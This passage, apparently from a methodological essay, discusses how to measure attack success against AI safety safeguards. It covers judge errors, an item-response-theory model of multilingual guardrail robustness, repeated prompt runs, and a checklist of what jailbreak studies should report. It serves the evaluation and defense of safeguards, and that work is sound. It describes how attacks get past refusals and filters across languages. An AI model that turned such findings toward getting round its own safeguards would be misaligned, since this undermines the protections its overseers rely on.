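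A single agreement figure, like the one Dhahbi and Thimmaraju give for their judge, isn't enough to make this correction. Davis and colleagues give more useful detail about their classifiers, separating the two kinds of error and reporting results for different kinds of response.

### Difficult prompts and repeated runs

Even with a perfect judge, one attack group may succeed more often because its prompts are harder to refuse. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the person answering it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied it to 61 configurations of models from five companies, with different randomness settings. They sent each configuration 315 prompts in ten languages, repeating every prompt ten times, and collected about 1.9 million responses.

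Their formula for the probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's robustness in English |
| δ | The change in that robustness in another language |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The difficulty that a language adds to every prompt |
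| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| a | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

Two models can have the same ASR in English even if one is more robust. With a equal to 1, a model with a robustness of 2 responds safely 73 percent of the time to a prompt of difficulty 1, as does a model with a robustness of 4 to a prompt of difficulty 3. Both have an ASR of 27 percent. The researchers can detect the difference in robustness because every model received the same prompts.

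The data alone don't determine all these quantities. If every prompt is harder to refuse in Swahili, the cause could be the language (γ) or a separate problem with each prompt (τ). To separate the two, the researchers chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed about equally difficult in every language, and assumed that most of the other prompt-specific effects were close to zero. An outside tester needs a similar anchor to find each safeguard's pass rate.

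The results also depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, only about 55 of the 100 prompts with the largest language-specific effects were the same from one choice to another. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but a developer shouldn't rely on the exact ranking.

Some differences between languages came from translation errors rather than safeguards. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest effects, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. An automated check also rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. Judging errors were probably a smaller problem, since the judge and two human evaluators agreed on 93 to 97 percent of 300 responses, though both evaluators were researchers on the study.

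#### Robustness is not a single safeguard

The robustness score θ describes the whole system. A safe response can come from a commercial model refusing or an input filter blocking the prompt, so θ combines their effects.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, and concluded that refusals come mainly from a shared mechanism. The same pattern would also be expected if careful companies improved several safeguards at once. Comparing different models' final responses can't distinguish these explanations.

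A tester could adapt the formula by replacing languages with attack types. After allowing for prompt difficulty, it would estimate how much each attack type helps against all models and how much more it helps against a particular one. This would make the Four-Checkpoint comparison fairer, but a large effect on one model would still not show whether its output filter or its refusal training was responsible.

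#### More runs or more prompts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues chose ten runs per prompt after simulating models in which a single underlying trait determined how safely they responded. With one response per prompt, the main pattern in the results explained only 24 percent of the variation, because random changes hid the trait. With ten responses it explained 73 percent, and with thirty more than 85 percent.

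Repeating a prompt reduces uncertainty about that prompt, but it doesn't make a small set more representative. Suppose a tester sends 20 prompts 50 times each, and half of the prompts always succeed while the other half always fail. The ASR is 50 percent, and treating the 1,000 responses as independent gives a margin of error of 3 points. But the tester tried only 20 different prompts, so the margin for similar prompts in general is about 22 points. A difference of 10 points between two such attack groups would be weak evidence that the safeguards they target differ.

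### What a study should report

Many studies leave out the information needed for these checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For each attack result, the survey records the target model, judge, attacker's access and number of attempts, where the source gave them. A study that blames a particular safeguard should report more than these four details.

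| What to report | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| The safeguard each attack targets, and the result expected if it is weak, both written down before testing | Whether the explanation came after the results |
| The model version, test dates and safety settings | Whether the safeguard was present and switched on |
| Where the goals and attacks came from, including any the researchers dropped | Whether selection or familiarity favored one group |
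| Results for the same goals in plain form and under every attack | Whether one group had easier goals |
| The result of every try, and the rule for counting success | Whether the gap remains with equal budgets |
| Both kinds of judging error for each model and attack group, with the number of human labels | Whether the judge created the gap |
| Margins of error that allow for repeated use of the same goals | Whether chance could explain the gap |
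| A test of the method on a stack with a known fault | Whether it can find the right safeguard |

Researchers have to plan for this before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that earlier studies had rarely kept enough detail for anyone to correct their comparisons later, so they had to run new experiments. Publishing every response could spread harmful material, and Luo and Han withheld the harmful text their attacks produced. A study could instead publish the verdict on every try and give the responses only to vetted reviewers, who could regrade them with a different judge.
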